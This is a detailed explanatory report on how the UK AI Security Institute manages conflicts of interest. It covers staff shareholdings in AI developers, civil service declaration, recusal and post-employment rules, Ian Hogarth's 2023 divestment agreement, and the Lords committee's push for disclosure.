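# Conflicts of interest at the UK AI Safety Institute: staff with shares in AI developers or past jobs at them

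## The institute, equity in AI companies, and the government's rules on private interests

The AI Security Institute is a research organisation within the British government. Its staff test the most capable AI models, often before release, to find out whether they could help someone carry out a cyberattack or acquire a weapon, how well their safeguards prevent misuse, and whether people could lose control of them. The developers of these models include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Developers also employ many of the people who know how to do such testing, and pay them partly in shares. Recruits from developers may therefore bring a conflict of interest, which is a private interest that could influence a public duty, or could reasonably be thought to.

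The government announced the institute in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, named its chair that June and later renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. It became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It began within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Under its founding paper, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), it was to evaluate advanced models, do basic safety research, and pass information between governments, companies and the public. It is not a regulator, does not certify any system as safe, and takes no responsibility for decisions to release a model. In 2023, the companies that built advanced models also did most of the evaluations of them, and nobody outside could verify the results. DSIT wanted the state to provide evaluations "independent of commercial pressures", and a tester's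 own shareholding could undermine that independence.

The AI Security Institute says on its website that it has a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, drawn from industry, universities and non-profit laboratories. One of its research directors came from Google DeepMind, and its vice-chair once led the governance team at OpenAI. Ministers use the staff's findings. In a statement to Parliament on recent AI incidents (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*), the AI minister Kanishka Narayan cited the institute's estimate that the length of cyber tasks models can reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024.

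All of this depends on access that developers give voluntarily. The institute has no legal power to make a company share a model (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*), and only legislation could give it one. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American officials had reviewed them, according to reports summarised in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). Access resumed after 17 days. This dependence gives the institute as a whole a reason to stay on good terms with developers, whatever its staff own. The rules on private interests apply to individuals and do not address that problem.

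The institute has since changed departments. On 22 July 2026 the government announced that it would divide DSIT's functions among other departments and move the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and sets rules for the whole civil service. The announcement, the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), also created a new AI Taskforce, which is separate from the institute although its name is similar to the institute's old one. The institute's website still named DSIT as its department in November 2026, but it was probably out of date, because the Cabinet Office had by then begun to announce the institute's appointments, starting with the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

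### How developers pay their staff in equity

Equity means shares, options to buy shares at a fixed price, or similar units that give their holder part of a company's value. Employees earn a grant of equity in instalments, a process called vesting, commonly over four years and with nothing for the first twelve months. Someone who leaves early gives up the unvested part and normally keeps the rest. Holders of options must pay the fixed price to turn them into shares, and may have only a limited time to do so after leaving.

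Vested equity can be hard to turn into money, especially in a private company. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose shares trade on a stock exchange, so a former employee can usually sell on any trading day. Staff with equity in a private company typically have to wait for a tender offer, a sale that the company organises at a set price. The company decides when to hold one, how much each person may sell and whether former staff may take part. Between these sales, a holder often needs the company's consent to transfer any equity. Even if the company lists on a stock market, existing holders usually cannot sell for some months, a period known as a lock-up.

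A researcher can therefore leave a private developer and still hold a large stake years later without having chosen to. Other former employees could have sold but preferred to wait for a higher price, and the two cases look the same to an outsider.

In an invented example, a researcher joins a private developer and receives 20,000 units, worth £5 each, which vest evenly over four years. She leaves after three years with 15,000 vested units and forfeits the other 5,000. She sells 3,000 units in a tender offer at £20 each, for £60,000. She then joins the institute on £100,000 a year, still holding 12,000 units. Investors later pay £50 a unit, so her remaining stake is worth £600,000 on paper, six times her annual government salary.

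Her manager now asks her to test her former employer's next model. Suppose a serious finding would delay the release and cut the value of her £600,000 holding by 5%, or £30,000, while a smooth launch would raise it by 10%, or £60,000. Real prices do not respond so neatly to one test, and the institute cannot block a release. But its findings can affect what a developer fixes, what ministers hear and what the public reads. Any of these may matter to investors, so a reasonable outsider would want to know about her holding.

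Moving her to a rival's model does not remove the conflict, since a damaging finding about the rival might raise the value of her own units. Selling the units can also be a problem. If her old employer holds a tender offer halfway through the testing and she sells then, she knows things about the model that the buyers may not.

### Loyalty and the next job

If she sells every unit before her first day, she no longer has money at stake, but she may still have ties to former colleagues and pride in a system she helped to build. If she left on bad terms, she could instead be biased against the company. She may also owe her former employer legal duties, usually confidentiality. An exit agreement, a contract some employees sign when they leave, may also limit what she can say about the company. Such duties can affect her work even if she feels no loyalty.

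The hope of a future job at an AI developer is a separate problem, and it can affect testers who have never worked for one. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with attracting top technical staff although it pays less than the private sector. Those staff could earn more by moving to a company they test, and the people who read their reports may later interview them for a job. These testers have no shares to sell and perhaps nothing to declare, because it is hard to record the hope of a job on a declaration form.

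### Which rules bind which people

Most government staff are civil servants, whether permanent or on fixed-term contracts. The Civil Service Code, which is based on a 2010 Act of Parliament, commits them to integrity, honesty, objectivity and impartiality. The Civil Service Management Code adds that they must not use their position, or what they learn in it, to further private interests. The Cabinet Office's *Declaration and management of outside interests in the Civil Service* gives more detailed guidance. It dates from June 2022, according to *Managing conflicts of interest* (2024), a report by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog.

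Under the guidance, recruits must declare every relevant outside interest before they receive a job offer, and must declare new ones as they arise. Relevant interests include shares in a business that their team or department is concerned with, and past jobs that bear on the new one. The interests of close relatives and friends also count, as far as the recruit can reasonably know of them. Recruits first judge for themselves what is relevant, though the Cabinet Office wants them to err on the side of caution. Failing to declare an interest can lead to disciplinary action.

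The declaration normally goes to the line manager, who decides what to do about it and records the decision. A senior officer, usually the head of human resources, oversees the process. Hard cases go to the permanent secretary, the most senior civil servant in the department, who may ask the Cabinet Office for advice. While the institute belonged to DSIT, that advice came from another department. Since the institute moved to the Cabinet Office in 2026, its own department has also written the rules, so the same permanent secretary is responsible for both.

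Very little of this becomes public. Departments must publish the relevant interests of their permanent secretary and of other senior civil servants who sit on the departmental board. They must also publish any paid outside jobs held by members of the Senior Civil Service (roughly deputy directors and above). These senior staff confirm each year that their declarations are up to date, but the confirmations are not published. The Cabinet Office does not require departments to publish anyone else's shareholdings. The researcher with £600,000 in her former employer could follow every rule and her holding would still not be published, so the absence of a published declaration is not evidence about what a particular person owns.

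DSIT described its own procedure only in general terms. In a parliamentary answer about broadband projects (Hurley and Bryant, 2024, *Broadband*), the minister Chris Bryant told the MP Patrick Hurley that DSIT set out a disclosure process in its terms and conditions and encouraged employees to come forward. The institute's requirements for its own researchers are a separate matter, and the record of them is incomplete.

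People whom a minister appoints directly to a role, often part-time or advisory, are not civil servants. In its published registers of interests, DSIT (2024) applied the Cabinet Office's *Code of Conduct for Board Members of Public Bodies June 2019* (2019) to them. The Cabinet Office wrote that code for the non-executive members of public boards, and it requires more openness than the civil service guidance. Appointees agree with the body and the appointing department how to handle their conflicts. They must then publicly declare, usually in a register, any interest of their own or of close family that may conflict, or may appear to conflict, with their duties. This generally includes all financial interests. They must also withdraw from discussing and deciding any matter in which they have a financial interest. For other interests, such as a friendship or an unpaid role, they must withdraw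 only if there is a danger of bias.

So an adviser who comes in a few days a month may have to publish holdings that a full-time tester declares only to a manager. One argument for this difference is that appointees are few, prominent and often keep outside careers, while the law protects junior officials' savings as private data. That argument is weaker when the junior official runs the tests.

Secondees work in government on loan from an outside employer and answer to both organisations. They usually stay for no more than two years and need to satisfy both sides that the arrangement avoids conflicts, according to Civil Service Careers' *Civil Service Secondments*. Government Digital and Data's *Digital Secondments Programme Brochure* (2024) sets out the common terms, though it covers a scheme for technologists across government, not the institute in particular. Secondees in that scheme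 stay on their employer's contract and usually on its payroll, and the department reimburses the cost. They must follow the Civil Service Code, the Management Code and the Official Secrets Act as well as their employer's standards.

A secondee declares outside interests when applying and whenever new ones arise. The host department records these interests and any action it takes on them, and the two organisations set out the other terms in a written secondment agreement. Government Digital and Data tells applicants to declare any overlap between their regular job and the government one. For an AI developer's employee seconded to the institute, the overlap would be almost total. Neither the brochure nor the Cabinet Office's guidance requires anyone to publish the agreement or the secondee's shareholdings.

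### Declaring, selling, stepping aside and keeping secrets

The government calls a step that reduces a conflict a mitigation. Declaration comes first, because a manager cannot act on an interest nobody has mentioned. Declaring an interest does not change the interest itself, and it helps only if the manager understands what the form describes. "Vested units in a private company" might mean £2,000 or £2 million, and the value can multiply between funding rounds while the entry stays the same.

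The manager's response depends on how they classify the interest. The Cabinet Office counts a conflict as actual if an existing interest creates a risk to the official's judgement, potential if an interest could do so in future, and perceived if a reasonable person would think there was a conflict. Managers must remove actual conflicts by changing someone's duties, taking them out of the decision, having them sell their holding, or ending a role. They may leave potential and perceived conflicts in place if they take precautions, such as closer monitoring or telling colleagues about the interest. On a plain reading, an official with a stake in the company whose model they are testing has an actual conflict. But the line manager decides, and the only check may be a second colleague, whose involvement the Cabinet Office treats as good practice.

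Divestment, which means selling or otherwise giving up a holding, is the most thorough remedy for a financial conflict, though it doesn't change a person's loyalties or job prospects. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, agreed in June 2023 to divest his investments in AI companies. A former employee of a private developer may be unable to divest until the next tender offer. A forced sale may also cost the seller a great deal if the price later rises, and a department that insists on one will lose some recruits.

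Recusal, taking no part in decisions that touch one's own interest, costs the individual no money, and a department can impose it the same day. It works well when the interest is narrow, as when a planning official sits out an application that affects their own house. But the institute tests models from a handful of competing companies and uses many of the same methods on all of them. A shareholder who is recused from one developer's tests may still help design them, set the threshold for an alarming result, or assess a competitor. Widening the recusal to cover all of that could leave the person with almost no work. Recusal also removes from the test someone who may know the model's design better than anyone else in government.

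Limits on sharing information address a different risk, that a tester will pass one company's secrets to another or trade on them. Secondees may not disclose confidential material during or after the secondment, and board members' duty of confidentiality also continues after their appointment ends. Insider dealing is a crime under the Criminal Justice Act 1993, but the offence mainly covers securities traded on markets, so it applies more readily to Alphabet's shares than to units in a private company. Breaches are hard to detect, and a researcher who returns to a developer will still remember how a rival's safeguards failed. Confidentiality also doesn't reduce bias in the test itself, and if anything makes it harder to spot, because fewer people see how the results were reached.

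### Leaving for a job at a developer

A separate set of rules, the Business Appointment Rules, governs the work people take up after leaving the civil service. Their first stated aim, in the Cabinet Office's *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants*, is to avoid reasonable concern that officials might be influenced by the prospect of working for a particular firm or sector. The others are to stop former officials exploiting their contacts or sensitive information, and to stop a firm gaining an improper advantage by hiring them.

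The Rules apply for two years after departure to members of the Senior Civil Service and normally for one year to more junior staff. Directors general and above must apply for permission to take any new job. Others must apply only if they meet any of several conditions, including that they had official dealings with the new employer in their last two years of service, or that they had access to commercially sensitive information about its competitors. A researcher who has tested models from several developers would probably meet both of these conditions if they moved to any one of them.

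The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) advised on the most senior cases until the government closed it on 13 October 2025 and divided its work (*ACOBA's closure*, 2025). Former ministers now apply to the prime minister's independent adviser on ministerial standards. Directors general and above, and special advisers of the same rank, apply to the Civil Service Commission, a statutory body independent of ministers. The prime minister makes the final decision for senior officials.

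The change made little difference to the institute's researchers. Departments handle the vast majority of applications, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Advising on exits* (2025), and did so before ACOBA closed. Isabel Doverty, ACOBA's last chair, thought restructuring would not be enough. *The end of Acoba* (Markson, 2025) reports that she warned MPs and the Cabinet Office that the rules needed to be simpler and stronger and that departments had to be more committed to them.

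A department can approve a move without conditions, or attach conditions that last up to two years from the person's last day. It may impose a waiting period, forbid lobbying, or bar the person from working in certain parts of the new employer's business. It can also advise that a job is unsuitable, for instance if the applicant has seen commercially sensitive information and no condition could remove the risk this creates. Departments publish a summary of the outcome only for senior civil servants. If a more junior tester leaves for a developer, the application and any conditions normally stay confidential.

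The Cabinet Office's list of people covered by these Rules does not include direct ministerial appointees. Under the board members' code, they follow any rules their own body has on later employment. The Rules do cover secondees, but Government Digital and Data does not normally expect an application from someone returning to their previous role because, in its view, the secondment agreement should already have dealt with the risks. This means there is normally no second check when a secondee returns, even if the agreement was weak.

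The rules also make some allowance for former developer staff who joined the civil service outright. The Cabinet Office's guidance on the *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants* treats a return to a former profession or career as a mitigating factor, because the applicant had experience of the field before entering government. Under the same guidance, officials are expected not to take jobs in a sector for which they held regulatory or commercial responsibility, but the institute is not a regulator. A researcher who came from a developer, spent two years testing its models and then applied to go back could therefore cite the earlier job in support of the application.

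## June 2023: the chair's agreement to sell his AI investments

On 18 June 2023 the government named Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair of the body that became the institute. Hogarth had founded Songkick, a live music start-up, and co-founded Plural, a venture capital firm. Such firms invest other people's money in young companies in return for fees and a share of the profits. According to *Ian Hogarth*, a profile from the technology conference Slush, he was a prolific angel investor before Plural, putting his own money into start-ups. Tech Monitor reported that month that, by his own account, he had backed more than 50 AI start-ups. Its reporter attributed them all to Plural, but many probably dated from his angel investing.

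One of Hogarth's investments was in Anthropic. Earlier in 2023 he had disclosed the small shareholding in an op-ed about the dangers of AI, which City AM's *AI Security Institute chair moves investment firm away from UK* mentions as the prelude to his appointment. In the op-ed he criticised the race between the leading developers and supported significant regulation of them. He wrote that he could no longer invest in companies that added to the race, though he planned to keep backing start-ups that worked on safety or on narrow uses of AI. His public criticism of a company he partly owned counts in his favour, but an appointee's published opinions are hardly a substitute for dealing with his shares.

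The post carried considerable authority. According to the UK government press release *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, he would report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. The taskforce had an initial £100 million and the freedom to make decisions quickly, on the model of the Covid-19 Vaccine Taskforce. AI companies had already promised it early or priority access to their models.

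The government addressed Hogarth's investments in two notes at the foot of the release. He had agreed to several mitigations, including selling personal holdings in companies that built foundation models (general-purpose AI systems trained on very large amounts of data) or safety tools for them. The mitigations were to address each potential conflict "with effect from the start of his role", with regular checks as the taskforce's work changed. The government did not name the companies or give a deadline for the sales.

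### What Hogarth agreed to

That September, Hogarth told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that his investments had been his greatest worry about the job (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). He said that he and Sarah Munby, then DSIT's permanent secretary, had reached the agreement by going through every investment he had made, identifying those within the taskforce's scope, and deciding what to do about them. Munby (2023) added in a letter to the committee that the review covered both his direct and indirect holdings. The mitigation depended on what the business did and what kind of holding he had in it.

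Munby and Hogarth signed a statement of the terms, which Munby declined to publish. The fullest public account is *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, which DSIT first published on 18 October 2024 and updated on 24 February 2025. It covers only the "principal requirements", so the signed statement may contain others.

The first requirement was that Hogarth would not hold investments directly related to the institute's work. Four of his holdings fell within its scope:

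- Anthropic, a developer
- Conjecture, a London start-up working on AI safety
- Lakera, which makes tools to protect AI applications from attack
- Stability AI, a London company best known for its image generator

He sold the first three. He also sold his stake in Faculty, a British company that builds AI systems for clients, although DSIT did not consider it in scope. Conjecture and Lakera are roughly the kind of company he had said in his op-ed he would keep backing. Including them was sensible because a body that tests models may recommend or buy safety tools, and its findings can create demand for them.

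Hogarth kept his Stability AI shares but "made arrangements" to receive no personal financial gain from them. DSIT has not explained what the arrangements were or why he did not sell. He might have promised the proceeds to a charity or put the shares in a trust for someone else's benefit. With a promise to a charity, he would keep his votes and perhaps his access to company information, and he might still care how much the charity received. Transferring the shares to a trust with an independent trustee would also take away his votes. DSIT's wording does not show how close the arrangement came to a sale.

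When Hogarth gave evidence to the Lords, Stability AI's head of public policy, Ben Brooks, sat on the same panel. Brooks welcomed Hogarth's appointment and urged the government to invest in openly available models as well as frontier models. Hogarth apparently still owned his shares in the company at the time, since DSIT called them his shareholding in its later declaration.

The second requirement was that the chair recuse himself from procurement decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest. Conflicts in procurement most obviously cost the taxpayer money, but procurement was a small part of what he could influence. He could also have a say in whose models the institute tested first, which risks it looked for, how it described the results, and what it advised ministers about open models, and the published terms do not require him to step back from any of these. This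 mattered little for companies whose shares he had sold, but for Stability AI it left the undisclosed arrangement as the only safeguard in these decisions.

The third requirement barred Hogarth from sharing non-public information from his role with outside interests. Suppose the institute finds that a certain kind of attack defeats the safeguards of every leading model. An investor who knows this before it is public can see that a start-up with a defence against the attack is a better investment than it seemed. The requirement stops Hogarth from telling his partners about the finding, but not from using it himself when he next assesses a start-up. The published terms contain no separate ban on using information in this way.

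### Why the sales used June 2023 prices

Because private shares can be slow to sell, Munby and Hogarth agreed on an unusual pricing rule. According to the declaration, Hogarth would sell his shares at their price on the date he became chair, whatever they were worth at the time of the sale. The rule was meant to prevent him from gaining from events after his appointment.

DSIT gives that date as 12 June 2023 in its list of his appointments and as 14 June in its account of the agreement. The difference has almost no effect on the price, because a private company's valuation usually changes only when it raises money or organises a share sale. Both dates are also before the government announced the appointment on 18 June, so the news could not have raised the price he received.

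In an invented example, a chair owns shares worth £100,000 on his first day. The company takes nine months to approve a buyer. Meanwhile it raises money at four times the earlier share price, partly because a government test of its new model went well. In an ordinary sale the chair would receive £400,000, of which £300,000 came from events during his time in office, including a test that he oversaw. Under the June 2023 rule, the buyer pays him £100,000 and gains the other £300,000.

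The rule therefore works only if the chair has no connection with the buyer, because a £300,000 discount to a relative or business partner would be a valuable gift. Nothing in the public record suggests that Hogarth sold to such a person. Private companies and their existing investors often have a right to buy shares before outsiders can, so they may well have been the buyers. But DSIT has not published the buyers' names or the dates of the sales. One more line in the declaration would have settled whether he had a connection with the buyers.

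It is less clear what happens when the value falls. If the £100,000 holding is worth £40,000 by the time of the sale, an independent buyer will not pay the June price, so either someone makes up the difference or the chair takes the loss. DSIT used a different formula in a later agreement with Matt Clifford, a technology investor who became the prime minister's adviser on AI opportunities in January 2025. Under DSIT's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests*, he had to sell his own stake in Faculty for no more than its price when he signed, so he could receive less. The table shows what the seller in the invented example would receive under each approach.

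| Value of the shares at the time of sale | Ordinary sale | Price fixed at the start | Price capped at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| £400,000 | £400,000 | £100,000 | £100,000 |
| £100,000 | £100,000 | £100,000 | £100,000 |
| £40,000 | £40,000 | £100,000, if anyone will pay it | £40,000 |

In theory, a fixed price is a better remedy than a capped one because the seller's proceeds no longer depend on how the company does. With a capped price, the official can't gain from a rise above the cap but can still lose money if the company's value falls, and so has a reason to avoid bad news about the company until the sale is complete. In practice, Hogarth's fixed price may have worked much like a cap, because it would be hard to find a buyer willing to overpay.

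Clifford's agreement also explains how to price private shares, which the published account of Hogarth's does not. The parties could use the most recent valuation. If there had been none in the previous 12 months, Clifford and the company would set the price and discuss it with DSIT. A company buying back its own shares has a reason to argue for a low price, though a seller whose price is capped has no obvious reason to do so. An old valuation can also be much too high or too low.

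Anthropic probably had a recent valuation. In early 2023 Clark reported, in *OpenAI Rival Anthropic Raises Funding at $4.1 Billion Valuation*, that the investment firm Spark Capital was leading a $300 million investment in the company. In May Anthropic announced that it had raised $450 million in a round led by Spark, but didn't give a valuation. Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026). That is about 366 times the $4.1 billion valuation from early 2023.

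For illustration, a stake worth $10,000 at the 2023 valuation would have been worth about $3.66 million at the listing if Anthropic had issued no more shares. But a company that raises money issues new shares, so each old share represents a smaller fraction of the company. If the stake's fraction had halved, it would have been worth about $1.83 million. The size of Hogarth's own stake and the price he got for it are not public.

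The pricing rule accounts for only part of such a difference. It cost Hogarth the rise in the price of his Anthropic shares between June 2023 and the day he sold them, which he had done by February 2025. The rest comes from changes in the price after the sale, which would have affected any seller. He told the Lords that the divestments were "a reasonably expensive thing to do", and that there was some "lunacy" in giving up valuable shares to take an unpaid job.

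The rule also meant that he had nothing to gain by delaying. This mattered because the sales took much longer than some people expected. Tech Monitor had reported that he would sell before he took over. In September 2023 he indicated to the Communications and Digital Committee that the process was not yet complete, and that the companies' handling of it was a reason to wait before publishing details. On 19 October Munby wrote that the two of them "are putting in place" mitigations for each holding. The chair was therefore still selling his stakes in AI companies for at least part of his first four months, while the taskforce was hiring researchers and preparing for the first global summit on AI safety.

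Selling at June prices has much the same financial effect as selling in June, which makes the government's original promise ("with effect from the start of his role") easier to defend. But Hogarth still had an interest in each start-up's survival, because he might have been left with nothing if it collapsed before the sale went through. DSIT has also not disclosed when he and Munby adopted the rule. If they agreed it some weeks after he started, he could have expected to profit from a rise in value during those weeks.

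### Plural

Hogarth's promise in June 2023 concerned his personal holdings. The agreement let him continue his normal business activities, including his duties as a general partner at Plural. He told the Lords that he was chairing the taskforce on top of his day job. Investing in start-ups remained his main occupation. By 2025 the public role took ten days a year, according to the minister Ian Murray's list of appointments (Murray (2025), in *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*).

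City AM found from company filings that Hogarth and his co-founder Taavet Hinrikus had each controlled 20% of Plural's UK management company, until a reorganisation during Hogarth's time as chair put that company under an Estonian parent. City AM also reported that Plural launched a second fund, with a target of €400 million, about 18 months after the firm began in June 2022.

Hogarth agreed to recuse himself from Plural's decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies directly within the institute's scope. The agreement also applies to "any direct economic interest in such companies", except where he is a minority passive investor in a collective investment vehicle, such as a fund that other people manage. This clause is poorly drafted and could mean either that he gave up his share of Plural's profits from those companies or only that he took no part in decisions about them. The exception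 does not clarify the meaning much, because a general partner in a venture capital firm is not normally passive.

The two readings lead to different results. Suppose, in another invented example, that Plural invests £5 million in a start-up that sells safety tools for foundation models, and the stake grows to £50 million after governments begin to require such tools. If Hogarth had given up his share of the profit, he would gain nothing. If he had only left the room when his partners voted, he could receive part of the £45 million gain while chairing an institute whose research helped make the case for the requirement. The public record does not appear to show whether Plural held a stake in any company directly in scope while he was chair.

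Hogarth could act as any other partner would for companies outside the scope. One of them was probably Unitary, which uses AI to detect harmful content on online platforms. He led Plural's investment in it, according to Slush. DSIT lists Unitary among his directorships but not among the four companies it named as in scope. Treating it differently from Lakera, which was in scope, is defensible because Unitary checks what people post, while Lakera protects AI systems themselves. But both sell safety products that rely on AI, so an official had to decide whether each was in scope.

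The chair was unpaid, and the government said when it appointed him that it wanted an active investor with connections across the industry. Both were reasons not to make him take leave from Plural, though that would have been simpler. Baroness Stowell, who chaired the Lords committee, told him that conflicts were inevitable in an appointment like his and needed to be managed. A full-time chair with no outside business would have had fewer conflicts, but the government might have had to look for a different kind of person.

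### Interests the agreement left in place

Hogarth declared other financial interests to Munby, which needed no mitigation because they did not relate to the institute's scope. His wife, the chief executive of a carbon removal start-up called Supercritical, had also invested in several companies that DSIT judged to be out of scope. DSIT has not named any of these interests or companies. Its decisions may all have been correct, but outsiders cannot check them. The scope was narrow enough to raise doubts, because a company that rents out computing power or builds applications on a developer's model can gain or lose from AI policy without making a foundation model itself.

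In Clifford's case, DSIT did publish a list, naming about 40 companies in which he had invested directly. The restrictions in his 2025 agreement covered AI applications, computing infrastructure and digital skills as well as models and safety tools. Their scope was wider partly because his job was to advise on AI across the whole economy. He also could not change his interest in any passive fund that gave him an estimated holding of more than £2,500 in a single company. The published terms for Hogarth contain no such figure. Exempting small holdings in funds that someone else runs is reasonable, but a passive stake in a fund with a large position in Anthropic could be worth more than a small direct stake.

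Selling shares also leaves working relationships intact. Clifford, who joined the institute's advisory board in November 2023, had money in the fund run by Hogarth's firm, Plural, and in Phasecraft, a quantum software company that Hogarth chaired. DSIT published Clifford's investments and Hogarth's roles on separate pages and listed no mitigation. There is no sign that the connection affected the institute's work, and people who invest in British technology companies often know one another. But part of an advisory board's job is to challenge the chair, and that is harder for someone whose money the chair helps to manage.

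The published terms give the least detail on what would happen when Hogarth left. Clifford had to stay out of his venture capital firm's investment decisions for ten weeks after his appointment ended, and to discuss with the permanent secretary how any confidential knowledge might affect his later investments. DSIT's account of Hogarth's agreement has no such provision. Munby told the Lords that the standard Business Appointment Rules would apply to everyone appointed to the taskforce at the end of their term. But Hogarth was a direct ministerial appointee, a group those rules do not list, and it is hard to see what would have made them binding on him unless the signed statement did so by contract.

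## September 2023 to November 2024: Parliament asks for the arrangements to be published

DSIT published its account of Hogarth's agreement 16 months after he became chair and 13 months after the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee first raised the matter. The committee, a cross-party group of peers from Parliament's unelected upper chamber, examines policy on media and technology. It can question ministers and officials in public and publish its letters to them, but it cannot order a department to act.

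In July 2023 the Communications and Digital Committee opened an inquiry into large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Hogarth was one of four witnesses at its first public hearing, on 12 September. The committee's chair, the Conservative peer Baroness Stowell, asked how he was managing his conflicts of interest, and in particular "the business that is still investing" in start-ups' new technology. She evidently meant Plural. Hogarth described the review of his own investments and the sales that followed, but he did not mention Plural, and nobody pressed him on it. The published terms on Plural date from 2024.

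Stowell then argued that as much openness as possible would protect Hogarth himself. She did not know whether DSIT had published anything about the steps it had taken, and said she might ask the technology secretary to do so. Hogarth welcomed the idea but wanted to wait until the sales were finished.

The peers were asking for the kind of disclosure that members of the Lords already make when they list their interests in a public register and declare relevant ones aloud. At the same hearing, Baroness Fraser of Craigmaddie declared her seat on the board of the British Library because the library houses the Alan Turing Institute, whose incoming chief executive was also a witness.

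### The signed statement stays private

Stowell wrote to DSIT's permanent secretary, Sarah Munby, on 22 September. Munby (2023) replied on 19 October that their signed statement was "commercially sensitive" and that publishing it would not be appropriate. She offered a summary instead, and a meeting to discuss the details.

The summary added little to what the government had announced in June. Munby wrote that the taskforce followed the same conflict of interest procedures as the rest of DSIT. The summary was vaguer than the June press release in one respect, because it mentioned only "appropriate mitigations" and not the sales that the press release had announced. The committee published her letter on 26 October, six days before the government's AI safety summit opened at Bletchley Park.

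There were legitimate reasons for some secrecy. A buyer who knows that a shareholder has to sell can hold out for better terms. News that a well-known investor is leaving a start-up may worry its other backers, even if he is leaving only because of a new job. Shareholders often owe private companies a duty of confidentiality. Hogarth also had a claim to keep the size of his savings private, and his wife had a stronger claim because she had taken no public job.

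But these reasons apply mainly to the amounts, buyers and timing of the sales, and hardly to a statement that the chair would sell certain holdings, stay out of certain purchasing decisions and keep official information confidential. At least one of the company names was already public, because Hogarth had disclosed his Anthropic shares in a newspaper.

A year later DSIT itself named the four companies within the taskforce's scope. The explanation most favourable to Munby is that the information stopped being sensitive once the sales were over, which would fit what Hogarth had told the peers. But outsiders most need to know about a holding while the official still owns it. Because DSIT waited, nobody outside government could check whether a decision in the taskforce's first months affected a company in which its chair still had shares. DSIT could have named the companies and described the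 mitigations at the start, kept the amounts and buyers private, and published an update as each sale closed.

At a hearing on 28 November, Stowell said that she was grateful for her continuing dialogue with Munby. Two days later she wrote to Munby again. The committee later cited this second letter to support its view that more openness at the outset would let appointees answer questions about their finances directly and with confidence. If a chair's terms are confidential and a journalist asks whether he still owns shares in a company that his staff are testing, he has to refuse to answer, which may look worse than the truth.

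### What the committee found

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published *Large language models and generative AI*, which includes a section on conflicts of interest, on 2 February 2024. The committee wanted the government to bring in more outside experts, and accepted that many of those who came from the private sector to lead major projects would have significant financial conflicts. It treated Hogarth's case as an example of a problem that would grow.

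Eight months after Hogarth's appointment as chair, a parliamentary committee noted that he and what it called his investment platform had previously made extensive investments in businesses directly associated with his new policy area. It cited his personal website and a page about Conjecture on Crunchbase, a commercial database of start-ups. The committee still had to piece together his investments from sources like these if it wanted to cite them in public.

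The peers had discussed the matter with Munby in private, so they knew more than they could publish. They commended Hogarth's commitment to public service, acknowledged the money it had cost him, and said they were "reassured by the seriousness with which Government treats these issues". A private briefing is a reasonable way to let Parliament examine sensitive material, but the public then has to rely on the peers' judgement, and the peers did not say that the mitigations were sufficient or whether they had read the signed statement.

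The committee also wrote that there was no suggestion of a link between Hogarth's investments, his appointment and later changes in government policy. It was referring to a shift during 2023 from promoting AI towards what the peers considered too narrow a focus on its most extreme dangers. The committee had some reason to address the point, because Hogarth had warned publicly about those dangers and had backed start-ups that might gain from greater concern about safety. But it gave the matter a single sentence and described no investigation, so the sentence is better read as recording that nobody had made such an allegation than as the result of an inquiry.

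The peers made two specific criticisms. The government had set no deadline for confirming publicly that the mitigations were complete, and it had not given the public enough information about what types of mitigation it was using. Even the perception of a conflict, they thought, could undermine confidence in the government's work on AI. They therefore recommended that for "high-profile roles in AI" the government should:

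- publish further high-level information about the types of mitigation it was arranging
- state publicly, within six months of the appointment, that the mitigations were complete

The peers made a modest request that acknowledged the need to balance privacy against transparency. They did not ask for the signed statement, the names of companies or the value of anyone's shares. They also did not define "high-profile". The term clearly covers the chair and might cover senior advisers, but probably does not cover the researchers who test the models.

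The owner of shares in a private company may not be able to sell them within the six-month limit. The committee did not say what the government should publish if a sale was still waiting for a company's consent. The simplest solution would be to publish a statement that the sale was unfinished. Hogarth's deadline would have been 12 December 2023, and a statement that day that he had sold two holdings but not yet sold two others would have been more useful than publishing nothing.

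### Regulatory capture

The committee discussed conflicts of interest alongside the broader problem of regulatory capture, in which officials come to serve the industry they deal with instead of the public. Lobbying can lead to capture, but the peers were also concerned that officials without technical knowledge would rely on a small pool of private experts, or that everyone involved would come to think alike. As a sign of growing private influence, they cited reports that large technology companies were funding the salaries of staff working on AI policy in the United States Congress.

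Some of the people who warned the committee about capture had interests of their own, though their warnings could still be right. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, feared that the largest developers would use speculative claims about risk to protect themselves from competition. But Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning who holds a chair named after DeepMind, shared this worry.

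The peers wanted DSIT and the regulators to measure how new policies affected competition, have outsiders challenge their work, train officials in the technology, and consult publicly on proposed technical standards. These remedies have little to do with what anybody owns, but they would help with problems that a declaration form would not reveal. For example, nobody on a testing team might own shares, but most of its members might have learned to test models at the same company. They may adopt that company's methods because those are the ones they know, and so miss the same failures as the company. An outside critic could notice this even though the team's declarations would show nothing wrong.

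### The government's reply

DSIT first responded on the day the report came out, with a statement rejecting its findings. At a Communications and Digital Committee hearing four days later, Stowell asked the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, why DSIT had rejected them. Donelan replied that the two sides had much in common but did not fully agree. The disagreement they then discussed was about the balance between safety and innovation, not conflicts of interest.

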